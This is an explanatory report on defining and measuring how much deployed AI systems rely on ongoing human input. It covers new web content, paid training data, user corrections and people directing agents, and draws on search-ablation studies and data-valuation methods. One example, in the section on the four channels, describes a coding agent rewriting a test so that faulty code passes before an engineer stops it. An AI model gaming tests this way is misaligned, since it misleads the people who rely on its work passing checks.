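# How much deployed AI depends on continuing human input

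## What counts as continuing human input

Chatbots, coding assistants and most other widely used AI products run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and then produce text of their own. People wrote most of what these programs first learned from, and they continue to contribute after that training. Reporters publish articles that a chatbot looks up, contractors grade its answers, users complain about its mistakes, and engineers tell a coding program that it is working on the wrong file. *Continuing human input* means work, writing, feedback or direction that people supply after a model's first training and that its later performance draws on. Anyone measuring how much a system would lose without such input first has to decide what to count.

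### Stock and flow

A model that has finished training holds a stock of past human work, absorbed from books, web pages, code and many other sources. New articles, grading work and corrections are a flow, because they arrive over time. The measurements in later sections concern this flow.

The privacy settings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, show the difference between continuing input and input that models have already been trained on. A user can switch off the use of their chats for training. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting*, the company then leaves that person's new chats, and the old ones it has stored, out of future training runs. Models that Anthropic has already trained keep whatever they learned from the user's earlier chats.

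Arguments about whether AI "needs" humans tend to confuse past human input with continuing input. No language model would exist without centuries of human writing, but we can't infer from this how much a deployed model depends on new writing. If everybody stopped writing on Monday, the model would still do algebra on Tuesday, but it might have no information about Monday's election.

Some ways of improving a model draw on both stock and flow. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* groups three current methods as extraction from "an existing human reservoir": enriching good internet text, paying experts to record how they carry out a task, and building exercises in which a model has to reproduce software that people wrote. For counting purposes, the old web text and software are stock, while the experts' recordings are flow because people have to do new work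 to make them.

Each batch of data is flow when it arrives and becomes stock once a training run has absorbed it, so any count needs to name a system and a date. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has been collecting data since about 2018, according to its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. "First training" means pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Work that a developer buys for later stages counts as continuing input. The pages that people write between one model and its successor also count if the assessment is of a product such as ChatGPT and not of a single model.

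### How developers build and run a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work of developing and deploying AI into six stages, from collecting data to updating a product already in use. In practice the stages overlap, and developers repeat them.

Developers and data workers first gather text, images and other material, then remove duplicates and harmful content and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. The human input at this stage comes from the people who made the material, who often don't know it is being used this way, and from the workers who sort it.

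The next stage is pretraining, which OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes in simple terms. The model receives a sentence with the last word missing and predicts that word. Its early guesses are close to random. Training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the guesses improve over a very large number of sentences. OpenAI describes the result as a set of adjusted numbers, not a library of documents. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and people other than the engineers who run it have little to do. The finished model has a knowledge cutoff, and its training data contains nothing from after that date.

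A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training shapes how it behaves and solves tasks. People write sample answers for the model to imitate. They also compare the model's answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it toward the kind they prefer. For mathematics and code, the training signal can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, though people may still set the problem or write the tests. Where no such check exists, an expert may write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another model uses to grade answers. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a model's judgments replace human ones, and synthetic data, which models generate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training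 as highly labour-intensive but says synthetic data is making it less so.

To turn the model into a product, developers add a chat window, safety filters and, very often, web search. Fetching documents for a model to read before it answers is called retrieval, and it lets the model use information newer than its training data. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on the European market on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 6 August as the latest date of data collection. Until OpenAI trains on newer material, information about an event in October has to come from outside the model, usually from a page that someone wrote and the system fetched. A web page can therefore reach the model through training or retrieval, and OpenAI runs a different crawler for each. According to Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024), GPTBot collects pages for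 training, while OAI-SearchBot serves ChatGPT's search function. Publishers can block either crawler and still allow the other.

Developers can also set the model up as an agent, a system that uses tools to act over several steps. They may give it a browser, a memory, control of a computer, and software that helps it plan. A person sets the goal and may then do nothing, or may watch and intervene. An intervention is any act by a person that corrects, stops, approves or redirects an agent while it is running.

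After release, developers collect user feedback, track the system's performance, train the model a little further and connect it to databases of recent facts. These steps keep the model current without repeating pretraining. A model in use is therefore rarely finished, and its users may be helping to make the next version.

### The four channels

Researchers often group the people involved by role. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, discusses data workers, developers and end users. For measurement, it is more useful to group human input by channel, meaning a route by which it reaches a system, because researchers can cut off a channel, at least in an experiment, and observe what happens.

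Fresh content is the most familiar of the four. Suppose a reporter covers a council vote on Tuesday. On Wednesday a resident asks a chatbot whether the library is closing, and the chatbot finds the article and answers from it. The reporter may never know the article was used this way. Months later, the same article may also become training data for a new model.

Paid training data is different because a model already in use does not get worse when the people producing the data stop. For example, a lawyer spends an afternoon writing the criteria for a good answer to a question about an unpaid deposit: it should name the right statute, mention the filing deadline and avoid promising a result. A developer can then grade thousands of answers against those criteria. OpenAI reports work of this general kind for GPT-6 Astra, saying that experienced professionals helped create data representing real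 knowledge work. If the lawyer quits, any loss would appear in later models.

A user who tells a chatbot that it has the wrong bus timetable is supplying a correction. This may repair the answer in that conversation, but it helps other people only if the developer keeps the correction and learns from it. The buttons under an answer are one way to collect such feedback. When a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down in Claude, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) treats such feedback as a form of participation separate from the content in training datasets, but warns that thumbs alone can produce a large amount of feedback with little depth. A different complaint, in an essay from the Social Science Research Council, is that hardly anyone regards this checking as work.

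The fourth channel is people directing agents. For example, an engineer sees a coding agent rewriting a test so that faulty code will pass, so she stops it and points to the actual fault. Her correction mostly helps with the task at hand, but some of its value may last longer, since OpenAI lists interactions with Codex, its coding agent, among the material it may train on. If her correction is used for training, it belongs to two channels, and adding the channels together would count it twice.

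### Borderline cases

#### Text written with AI help

Much new writing is now partly the work of a model. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start from two easy cases: an author who has AI polish a finished document has still written it, and someone who gets pages of text from a short prompt has contributed little. For the ground in between they propose a ratio,

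$$\phi = \frac{I(x;y)}{I(y)}, \qquad I(x;y) = I(y) - I(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is what the person put in and $y$ is the finished text. $I(y)$ is the text's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would have produced it unprompted. $I(y \mid x)$ is the surprisal that remains once the model has the person's input. Suppose a text has a surprisal of 1,000 bits, and that this falls to 250 when the model also has the author's draft. The draft accounts for 750 bits, and the human contribution is 0.75. If the author had typed only a title, and the surprisal had fallen to 900, it would be 0.1.

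The ratio is clear and computable, but it takes no account of where the person's information came from. Someone who pastes in another chatbot's answer, or makes up a quotation, can score as high as someone who spent a week in an archive. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) offers a better test here. It models a population in which some people find facts out for themselves and others ask an AI system, and both groups then write the text that trains the next system: "Learners write what they found; askers write what they were told." On this test, text counts as fresh human input to the extent that it carries something a person found out, witnessed or decided. A nurse's account of a night shift counts even if a chatbot tidied every sentence, but a person's paraphrase of a chatbot's answer does not. Someone who checks an AI draft against the records and corrects it also contributes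 the result of that check. Finished text rarely shows which of these happened, so an honest count of human writing on the web will often have to be a range.

#### A user's prompt

Knowledge or guidance in a prompt counts as human input if the system lacked it and then used it. Examples are the fact that nobody ever signed a contract's second annex, or a suggestion that a bug is probably in the login code. A bare request, such as an instruction to summarise a contract, does not count. Counting requests would make the measure pointless, because every system needs one to produce output, and so even a pocket calculator would be classed as wholly dependent on people.

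A prompt can also become a contribution later if the developer trains on it, which depends on the terms of the account. Anthropic's consumer products have a setting that lets users allow training on their chats. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not train on chats from its commercial products by default, unless the customer reports feedback or otherwise agrees.

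Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, count more activity as human input. In their mathematical model of people, AI and the web, the gain from human feedback rises with the number of queries. That is a reasonable simplification in a model with five variables, but a count of inputs on that basis would include people who ask, read the answer and leave. Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *The Dimensions of Data Labor*, use the term "legibility" for whether users know that a company is capturing their labour. Legibility bears on fairness to the user but doesn't change how much the model learns.

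#### The developer's own staff

Employees count when they contribute through one of the four channels. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 mentions data derived from employees' use of internal versions. OpenAI names employees as a source of human feedback, along with hired trainers, consenting users and red teamers, who try to provoke harmful output. If employees didn't count, a company could appear to reduce its dependence on people just by moving its contractors onto the payroll. The definition of data work in *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) similarly covers the human labour necessary for data production, whether users, developers or outsourced workers do it.

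Continuing input excludes the work of engineers who design the training run or keep the chips cool, since every product needs people to make it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a closer case. It is a written set of principles used in training, and it serves much the same purpose as a rubric. Writing a new version is therefore continuing input, while the version an existing model was trained on is stock.

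#### Moderation

Moderation covers several jobs, and the right channel for each depends on where the moderator's decision ends up. The work of volunteer editors who delete machine-written filler from an encyclopedia belongs with fresh content, even if they write nothing new, because it changes what a search tool finds and what the next model learns. Nettasinghe and Zhao represent such people as a gate that AI-written material must pass through to enter the web's archive.

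Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, interviewed workers in China and Australia who prepare datasets for AI models. People in this industry categorise, label, test and moderate large volumes of material, and their work counts as paid training data. Other people review cases while a system is running. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, describe the usual arrangement, in which software handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to human experts. A platform that sells "AI moderation" this way is also selling its reviewers' decisions. These reviewers fit best under direction, because they decide the cases the software passes to them.

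### Who needs the answer

A company that buys an AI system also depends on the human input that the system relies on. If publishers block the search crawler, or the engineers who supervised the agents leave, the system may not perform as well as it did when the company tested it.

The size of the loss affects contributors' data leverage, the power people gain over a technology's owner because the technology needs the data they produce. But a system that depends heavily on a channel may depend very little on any one person in it.

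According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content, including user data and synthetic data, and since 2 August 2026 providers that fail to do so have risked a fine. The summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a token being a word or part of one. Neither summary includes an estimate of how much worse the model would perform if one of its human sources stopped supplying data.

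## How to define dependence so that it can be measured

A figure for "dependence on humans" means little unless the evaluator states five choices: which system they tested, on which task, which channel of human input they cut, for how long, and what they compared the result with.

An evaluator could define a tax chatbot as the bare language model or as the whole product, including its web search and the staff who handle hard cases. A buyer needs to know about the whole product. The choice of task matters at least as much, since only some questions, such as one about last week's budget, need new human writing to answer. An evaluator who wants a single figure should draw test questions from those customers ask, in the same proportions.

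The evaluator also needs to define what the channel includes. "Fresh content" might mean every page published since the model's knowledge cutoff, or only accountants' websites. Suppose the evaluator blocks the accountants' sites, but the score barely changes because the chatbot finds the same rule in a tax authority bulletin. This would show that the product can do without those sites, but it could still depend on people writing, since officials wrote the bulletin.

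### The formula

Let $S$ be the system's score with all its inputs, $S_c(t)$ its score at time $t$ after someone cuts channel $c$, and $B$ a baseline, which is either chance or the score of the tool that people used before. Dependence on the channel is then

$$D_c(t) = \frac{S - S_c(t)}{S - B}.$$

If the tax chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly, drops to 50% without fresh content, and replaced a keyword search tool that answered 30% correctly, then $D = (80 - 50)/(80 - 30) = 0.6$. Losing fresh content removes 60% of the chatbot's improvement over the old tool.

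*Data Leverage* (Vincent, 2022), a dissertation on how the public can put pressure on technology companies, applies the same ratio to groups who withdraw their data. The ratio allowed Vincent to compare film recommendations, image recognition and the detection of abusive comments, which researchers score in quite different ways.

His results also show how much the measured loss depends on the baseline. For most tasks he used the score of a model trained on 1% of the data. In image recognition with ten categories, that score was about 10%, no better than guessing. But the detector of abusive comments already scored about 0.9 with 1% of the data, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. If such a detector fell from 0.96 to 0.93, it would lose half of its advantage over the 0.9 baseline but only about 7% of its advantage over guessing. Readers therefore need to know which baseline the evaluator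 chose.

Vincent published the raw scores next to the ratio, which is also good practice because the ratio can be small even when mistakes rise sharply. If a system's accuracy on yes-or-no safety checks falls from 99% to 97%, it makes three times as many mistakes, but its dependence against a baseline of 50% is only 0.04.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, use a related measure. They subtract the AI's score alone from the joint score of a person working with the AI, then divide by the joint score. This is the formula above with $B = 0$. It works for tasks on which doing nothing scores zero, but on a multiple-choice test it understates the human share because it credits the AI with points that random guessing would earn.

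$D$ can also be negative, if the system improves when the input stops, or above 1, if the system ends up worse than the baseline. When $S$ and $B$ are close, small random differences in the scores produce extreme values of $D$, so the raw scores are a better guide.

### Immediate and adapted dependence

Immediate dependence is the value of $D$ right after the cut, before anyone has responded. Adapted dependence is the value that remains once the developer has found substitutes. Suppose the makers of the tax chatbot spend six months licensing a database of rates and teaching the model to use it, raising the score from 50 to 72. Immediate dependence is then 0.6 and adapted dependence is 0.16. The first figure matters to someone who needs an answer during filing week, but a publisher negotiating a five-year licence should expect the developer to consider the second. The lower figure doesn't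 show that dependence on *people* has fallen, because somebody has to keep the database up to date.

When some channels of human input stop, the loss starts small and grows. Immediate dependence on paid training data is zero, since any loss shows up only in later models. The loss from missing fresh content grows as time passes after the knowledge cutoff. A single measurement can therefore mislead in either direction, and it should always include a date.

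Over longer periods, $S$ also needs care, because the right comparison is with the same system on the same date with the channel still open. Models are improving so quickly that a before-and-after comparison will often show no loss. If the chatbot is back at 80 a year after the cut, but would have reached 90 with the channel open because of a better underlying model, dependence is $(90-80)/(90-30)$, or about 0.17, not zero.

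Most experiments don't measure adapted dependence. Vincent trained his models with the same settings regardless of how much data they had, and he pointed out that a company with less data might do better with different settings or a different algorithm. His figures are therefore closer to immediate dependence. A proper test of adapted dependence would give a development team a budget and a deadline and let it look for replacements. The evaluator would also have to report the budget, because a replacement that restores the score is much less useful if it costs ten times as much.

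Di Santi and Florida propose regular "AI-off" tests, in which people work without AI to find out whether their skills are declining. An evaluator could do the reverse, regularly running the AI system without its human contributors to find out whether its dependence on them is falling.

### Why counting inputs misleads

Hours worked, tokens supplied and money spent do not measure dependence, although these counts are often already available and take much less work to obtain than experimental results.

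A pharmacist might spend ten minutes writing a fifty-word notice that a manufacturer has recalled a drug. The notice would be a negligible share of the trillions of tokens a model trains on, but if no other page reports the recall, a chatbot that can't read the notice may go on recommending the drug. By contrast, contractors could spend thousands of hours sorting photographs of cats and dogs, and the developer would lose almost nothing if they stopped, because existing models can do the sorting.

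Spending has a similar problem. The price of an input depends largely on how easily the buyer could get a little more of it elsewhere, whereas dependence concerns what happens when the whole supply stops. If a developer spends a lot on experts, that could mean their work is irreplaceable, or just that the developer buys a lot of it.

Some inputs have negative value. *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) valued patient records from 22 British health centres by how much they helped a model predict disease. For colon cancer, the records from Nottingham had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole population, but Nottingham patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly in age, which may be why their records made the model's predictions worse. Measuring contributions by the number of patients would have credited Nottingham with a positive one.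 *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) found that about 16% of the Pile, a collection of text that its makers had already cleaned several times, had negative value in training a language model.

### When channels interact

Cutting one channel at a time and adding up the losses gives the wrong total if channels can replace or depend on each other. Suppose a travel chatbot can learn about a changed bus timetable from either a news page or users' corrections. It scores 90 with both channels, 85 with either alone and 50 with neither. An evaluator who cuts the channels one at a time sees the score fall by 5 points each time and might conclude that people contribute 10 points, but cutting both channels together lowers the score by 40.

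Now suppose that each channel helps only when the other is present. For example, paid trainers have taught a model to search, and reporters write the pages it finds. The model scores 90 with both channels and 50 with only one or neither. Removing either channel alone lowers the score by 40 points, so the two separate losses add up to 80, twice the 40 points lost when both are removed.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the joint gain between the channels. Start with neither channel and add them one after the other, crediting each with the improvement at the moment it arrives. Then do the same in the opposite order and take the average. Write $v$ for the score with a given set of channels. The value of channel $a$ is

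$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(a) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(a,b) - v(b)].$$

With substitutes this comes to $\tfrac12(85-50) + \tfrac12(90-85) = 20$. With complements it is $\tfrac12(50-50) + \tfrac12(90-50) = 20$.

| | Both | One only | Neither | Loss from cutting one | Loss from cutting both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 90 | 85 | 50 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
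| Complements | 90 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

For any set $N$ of $n$ channels, the general formula averages a channel's contribution over every group $T$ of other channels that it could join:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\,[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)].$$

Ghorbani and Zou derive the formula from conditions that a fair division should meet. A contributor who never changes the score gets nothing, contributors with identical effects get the same amount, and a contributor's value across separate tasks is the sum of its values on each. Only one formula meets these conditions and also makes the shares sum to the total gain. In the two-channel example, the channels have identical effects and the total gain is 40, so each gets 20.

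This is also the method's weakness for measuring dependence. If one group of contributors leaves, the system loses 5 points in the first case and 40 in the second, yet the Shapley value is 20 in both. The Shapley value measures a group's fair share of the score, but someone planning for an interruption needs to know how far the score would fall. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by also reporting an interaction term, $v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$, which is −30 for the substitutes and +40 for the complements. It is better still to publish the score for every combination of channels. Four channels make only 16 combinations, which is manageable if the evaluator can switch the channels off, but expensive if removing some of them requires training a new model.

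### One contributor and all contributors

Researchers have worked on the same problem at a much finer scale, asking what a single document or person adds to a model. The simplest method is leave-one-out, which means retraining the model without the item and measuring the change. For language models, this takes far too much computation to be practical. *LoRIF* (2026) presents a method that needs less computation and checks it against real leave-one-out results for just 50 text sequences, using GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. Because randomness in training can hide the effect of removing one sequence, the check repeated everything 50 times, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

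Data Shapley applies the Shapley formula to training data, treating each item or contributor as a player. It accounts for overlap between contributions, but an exact calculation needs a score for every possible subset, as *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) notes in proposing faster approximations. Twenty contributors already have more than a million subsets. Ghorbani and Zou approximate the values by sampling random orders, adding contributors one by one, and stopping when further additions barely change the score, but this still requires training many models.

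Wang and colleagues avoid retraining by measuring each example's contribution during a single training run. At each step, their method compares the direction in which an example pushes the model's weights with the direction that would reduce the model's errors on a set of test examples, then adds up the results over the run. The fastest version takes about as long as ordinary training, but it treats contributions within each step as additive, so it misses the overlap between examples. The Shapley value is attractive because it accounts for that overlap. The developer also has to choose the test examples before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out, so the method can't measure contributions to a task that someone thinks of after the model's release.

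Influence functions start from a finished model. They estimate what leave-one-out would show by calculating the effect of giving an example very slightly less weight. For a training example $z$ and a test question $z'$, the estimate is, up to a constant,

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where $L$ is the model's error, each $\nabla L$ is the direction in the space of weights in which that error rises fastest, and $H$ describes how the training error curves around the final weights. A positive value predicts that the model would do worse on $z'$ without $z$. For a large model $H$ is far too big to invert, so researchers use approximations. With these, according to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the company's researchers applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. A small fraction of the training data carried most of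 the influence on a typical answer, but the influence of any one passage was still slight.

The estimates are less reliable than the formula suggests. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which they only weakly matched the actual effects of removing or reweighting data in language models. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. They did on average, but inconsistently. For facts such as the capital of France, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences in the Wikipedia-trained models mentioned both terms, such as Paris and France. Another 66% mentioned just one.

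Their retraining results are more useful here than the influence scores. Removing sentences with words like "anymore" and "ever" in negative contexts cut accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%, so $D$ is about 0.89. Removing the sentences that supported particular facts lowered accuracy on those facts from 18.8% to 15.1% in one model and from 20.5% to 17.3% in another, so $D$ is about 0.2 or less. The models kept most of their accuracy on those facts despite the thorough filtering, perhaps because they learned from related facts or from sentences that the filter missed.

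Researchers usually estimate the influence of a group of examples by adding up the individual influences, which again ignores that examples can substitute for one another. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that these sums ranked groups in roughly the right order but could be far off on the size of the effects. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples, which is positive when the two push the model in similar directions. The estimated effect of removing two near-duplicates together is then larger than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, as it should be. The correction brought estimates closer to the results of actual retraining in all six combinations of dataset and model they tried, but the models were small classifiers,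 not language models.

The difference between the effect of one work and the effect of many has come up in court. On his site, nickmvincent, Vincent discussed a claim by an expert witness for Meta, which makes the Llama models, that a single book changed performance on standard tests by less than 0.06%, no more than noise. But Meta had also tested books in bulk. According to the news site dev.ua, which reported on the court documents, adding science, technology and fiction books improved Llama's result on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, by 4.5%, and adding fiction alone improved it by 6%. The Authors Guild reports that the judge described books as "especially valuable training data". The small effect of one book is consistent with the larger effect of many, because one book has more near-substitutes than books as a class. Vincent argues that no technical rule can determine the right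 group size for a market or a lawsuit, because it depends on which contributors can act together.

His dissertation shows the same thing. In three of his four tasks, a model trained on data from a random fifth of the contributors (or on a random fifth of the data, where contributors weren't recorded) kept about 80% or more of the full model's advantage over the baseline. In the remaining task, a tenth was enough. If four-fifths of the contributors left, the model would therefore lose only about a fifth of its advantage, and it would lose the rest if the remaining contributors left too.

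An influence score should not be treated as a direct measure of dependence, for two further reasons. First, the score describes a past training run. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that most influenced a model need not be the ones to show it next. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the value of material changes even during a run, with scientific and technical text becoming more important late in training. Second, different methods give different scores, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A publisher seeking payment and a developer resisting it both have a motive to do so. Anyone relying on such scores should ask for a check by retraining,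 although this takes a lot of computing. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, the check alone took about 5,700 hours of processor time.

### Which evidence to trust

The best evidence of immediate dependence in a product that people are using is an A/B test, followed by an ablation and then a natural experiment. An observational log is much weaker evidence than any of these. For adapted dependence, a natural experiment can be the best evidence, because it may be the only case in which a real developer has had months to respond to a real cut in human input.

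In an A/B test, the operator randomly gives some users a version without the channel and compares them with the other users. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups is probably due to the missing channel, and the test covers tasks that users actually do. Outsiders can't run such a test, and few companies would leave customers with a worse product for a year. A/B tests suit search or human review, which an operator can switch off for one user and not another. Training data is harder to test this way because the comparison needs a second model. With user corrections, the test will underestimate the loss if people in the cut-off group still benefit from what others reported.

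An ablation removes the component under controlled conditions, usually on questions with known answers. Outside researchers can do this, for example by switching off a chatbot's search. An ablation establishes cause well, but only for the system and questions tested. Sindlinger and colleagues trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what current commercial models use, so their percentages may not apply to those models. An ablation also doesn't measure adaptation unless the experimenters allow for it.

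A natural experiment uses a difference that arose for reasons unrelated to the question. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) studied 12,916 books, about half of which were in Books3, a pirated collection that developers could use for training. They asked commercial models to fill in the missing name of a character in a passage. Because the pirated books might also be more famous, they used year of publication to isolate the effect of inclusion. A book's year strongly affected its chance of being in the collection, probably because the pirate library behind it was busier in some years than in others. Inclusion raised accuracy by 21–23% in OpenAI's models and by 7–9% in most of the others, with no detectable effect in the smallest. The gain was greater for less popular books, which have fewer summaries and discussions elsewhere that could substitute for the full text.

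This design works on commercial models even when their developers disclose little, but it assumes that the year of publication affects a model's knowledge of a book only through the pirated collection. That assumption could fail if, for example, books from some years have had more time to attract reviews. Filling in names is also a narrow test, and it measures what a model knows about one book rather than how useful the model is.

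Observational logs record what happened, such as how often a chatbot opened a news page or an engineer stopped an agent. They show where people are involved and cover far more cases than any experiment, but they don't show what would have happened without the human input. A chatbot may cite a page for an answer it could have given without it. People also tend to step in when a task is going badly, so a log can make human help look harmful. Vincent faced this problem when he estimated how much links to Wikipedia increased activity on Reddit and Stack Overflow. He gave a simple comparison as an upper bound, and lower estimates that adjusted for other differences between posts. The adjustment can only cover recorded differences, so even the lower estimates may be too high.

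## Testing dependence on fresh content by switching off search

Fresh content is the easiest of the four channels to cut off. Chatbots read new pages through a search tool, and programmers can usually run the underlying model without it. An evaluator can therefore ask the same model the same questions with and without search, and treat the difference in scores as the immediate loss. Researchers who have done this report very different losses, largely because they asked different kinds of questions.

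### How a chatbot searches

Whether a search happens depends first on the model. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Developers' instructions explain part of such differences. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's total.

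When a model searches, it writes its own queries. ChatGPT sends about three per prompt, most much shorter than the prompt itself. A search engine then ranks pages and returns links with titles and short extracts, called snippets. The ranking limits which information reaches the model, and it varies by company. In chat logs that users donated to Amani and colleagues, Reddit and YouTube dominated ChatGPT's search results but were absent from Claude's.

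After searching, the model can open some of the pages or answer from the snippets alone. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, opened no pages in 54% of the cases where it searched.

Finally, the model writes an answer that mixes what it retrieved with what it learned in training. The answer's citations don't reliably show which claims came from retrieval. Depending on the system, Amani and colleagues could match 14–53% of claims only to pages the model had retrieved but not cited, and they found no matching retrieved page for at least 15%. Switching search off avoids this problem because the evaluator doesn't need to know which page supplied which claim.

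### A test on same-day news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test on news so far in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They collected articles on each of 14 days in February 2026 from six regional BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to turn these into 25 questions per service per day, or 2,100 in total, each with five possible answers. One question asked which city had hosted the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia.

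Six chatbots answered the questions with search on, typically within a day of publication. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

The researchers then switched search off for the questions from the US and Canada service. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4 had the largest drop, 46 points, from 97% to 51%. GPT-5 had the smallest, 31 points.

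To apply the formula for dependence, take 95% as the score with search, 57% as the score without it, and 20% as the baseline, since blind guessing gets one question in five right:

$$D = \frac{95 - 57}{95 - 20} = \frac{38}{75} \approx 0.51.$$

Without search, the chatbot loses about 51% of its advantage over guessing. If the baseline were set to zero instead of the guessing score, the loss would be 38/95, or 40%.

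The correction for guessing assumes that a model either has the answer or picks at random from five options. If it has the answer to a share $k$ of the questions, its score is $k + 0.2(1-k)$, so a score of 57% implies that it had the answer to about 46% of them. That estimate is probably too high, because a model can often rule out two or three implausible options without any information about the day's events, and its guesses then succeed more than one time in five. People who ask a chatbot about the news don't usually give it options to rule out.

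Suzgun and colleagues tested the effect of the question format on a single day in April. When they removed the answer options, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Accuracy also depended on the user getting the facts right. In a separate test of four of the chatbots, they added a false detail to each question, and accuracy dropped from 88–96% to 19–70%.

The choice of the BBC also matters because its reporting is prominent on the web and other outlets often cover the same events. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90% of the questions correctly without ever citing the BBC, which restricts AI companies' crawlers, so it must have found most of the facts elsewhere. A story that only one local paper covers would be harder to find.

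Measured dependence can be lower on such stories, even though we might expect it to be higher. GPT-5's score on Hindi questions fell only 15 points, to near 60%, when the researchers switched search off, so its dependence was roughly 15/55, or 0.27. The figure is low because GPT-5's search was finding less of what Hindi-speaking journalists had written, so switching it off removed less. For Hindi questions, the chatbots often retrieved English pages that gave different details. For example, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources gave 10–12%.

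### Why scores without search differ

*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) used harder questions, which required a model to combine several articles and write its own short answer. Its main test has 200 human-checked questions about events in November and December 2025. Nine model configurations answered 3.5–21.5% of them correctly without search and 27–84.5% with it.

Walters and colleagues chose 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as who runs PayPal or which club a footballer plays for. In one version of the test, models judged whether claims were accurate. Without search, they were right 46–58% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and search added 27–42 percentage points. Model size made little difference, and the smallest model, with 8 billion weights, scored highest without search.

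*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports scores both with and without search only for 783 questions about facts from before the models' knowledge cutoffs. Search raised GPT-5 mini's score from 52% to 85% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 41% to 75%. The paper's scores without search for two larger models don't match its own breakdown of right and wrong answers, so the two small models' scores are safer to rely on.

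The table applies the formula to one or two results from each test.

| Test | Answer format | With search | Without search | Guessing | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, typical scores | Five options | 95% | 57% | 20% | 0.51 |
| Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | Short answer | 84.5% | 10% | 0% | 0.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Short answer | 74% | 21.5% | 0% | 0.71 |
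| Walters and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | Accurate or not | 97.5% | 55.7% | 50% | 0.88 |
| Walters and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | Short answer | 93.5% | 23.3% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Kale, GPT-5 mini | Short answer | 84.6% | 52.3% | 0% | 0.38 |

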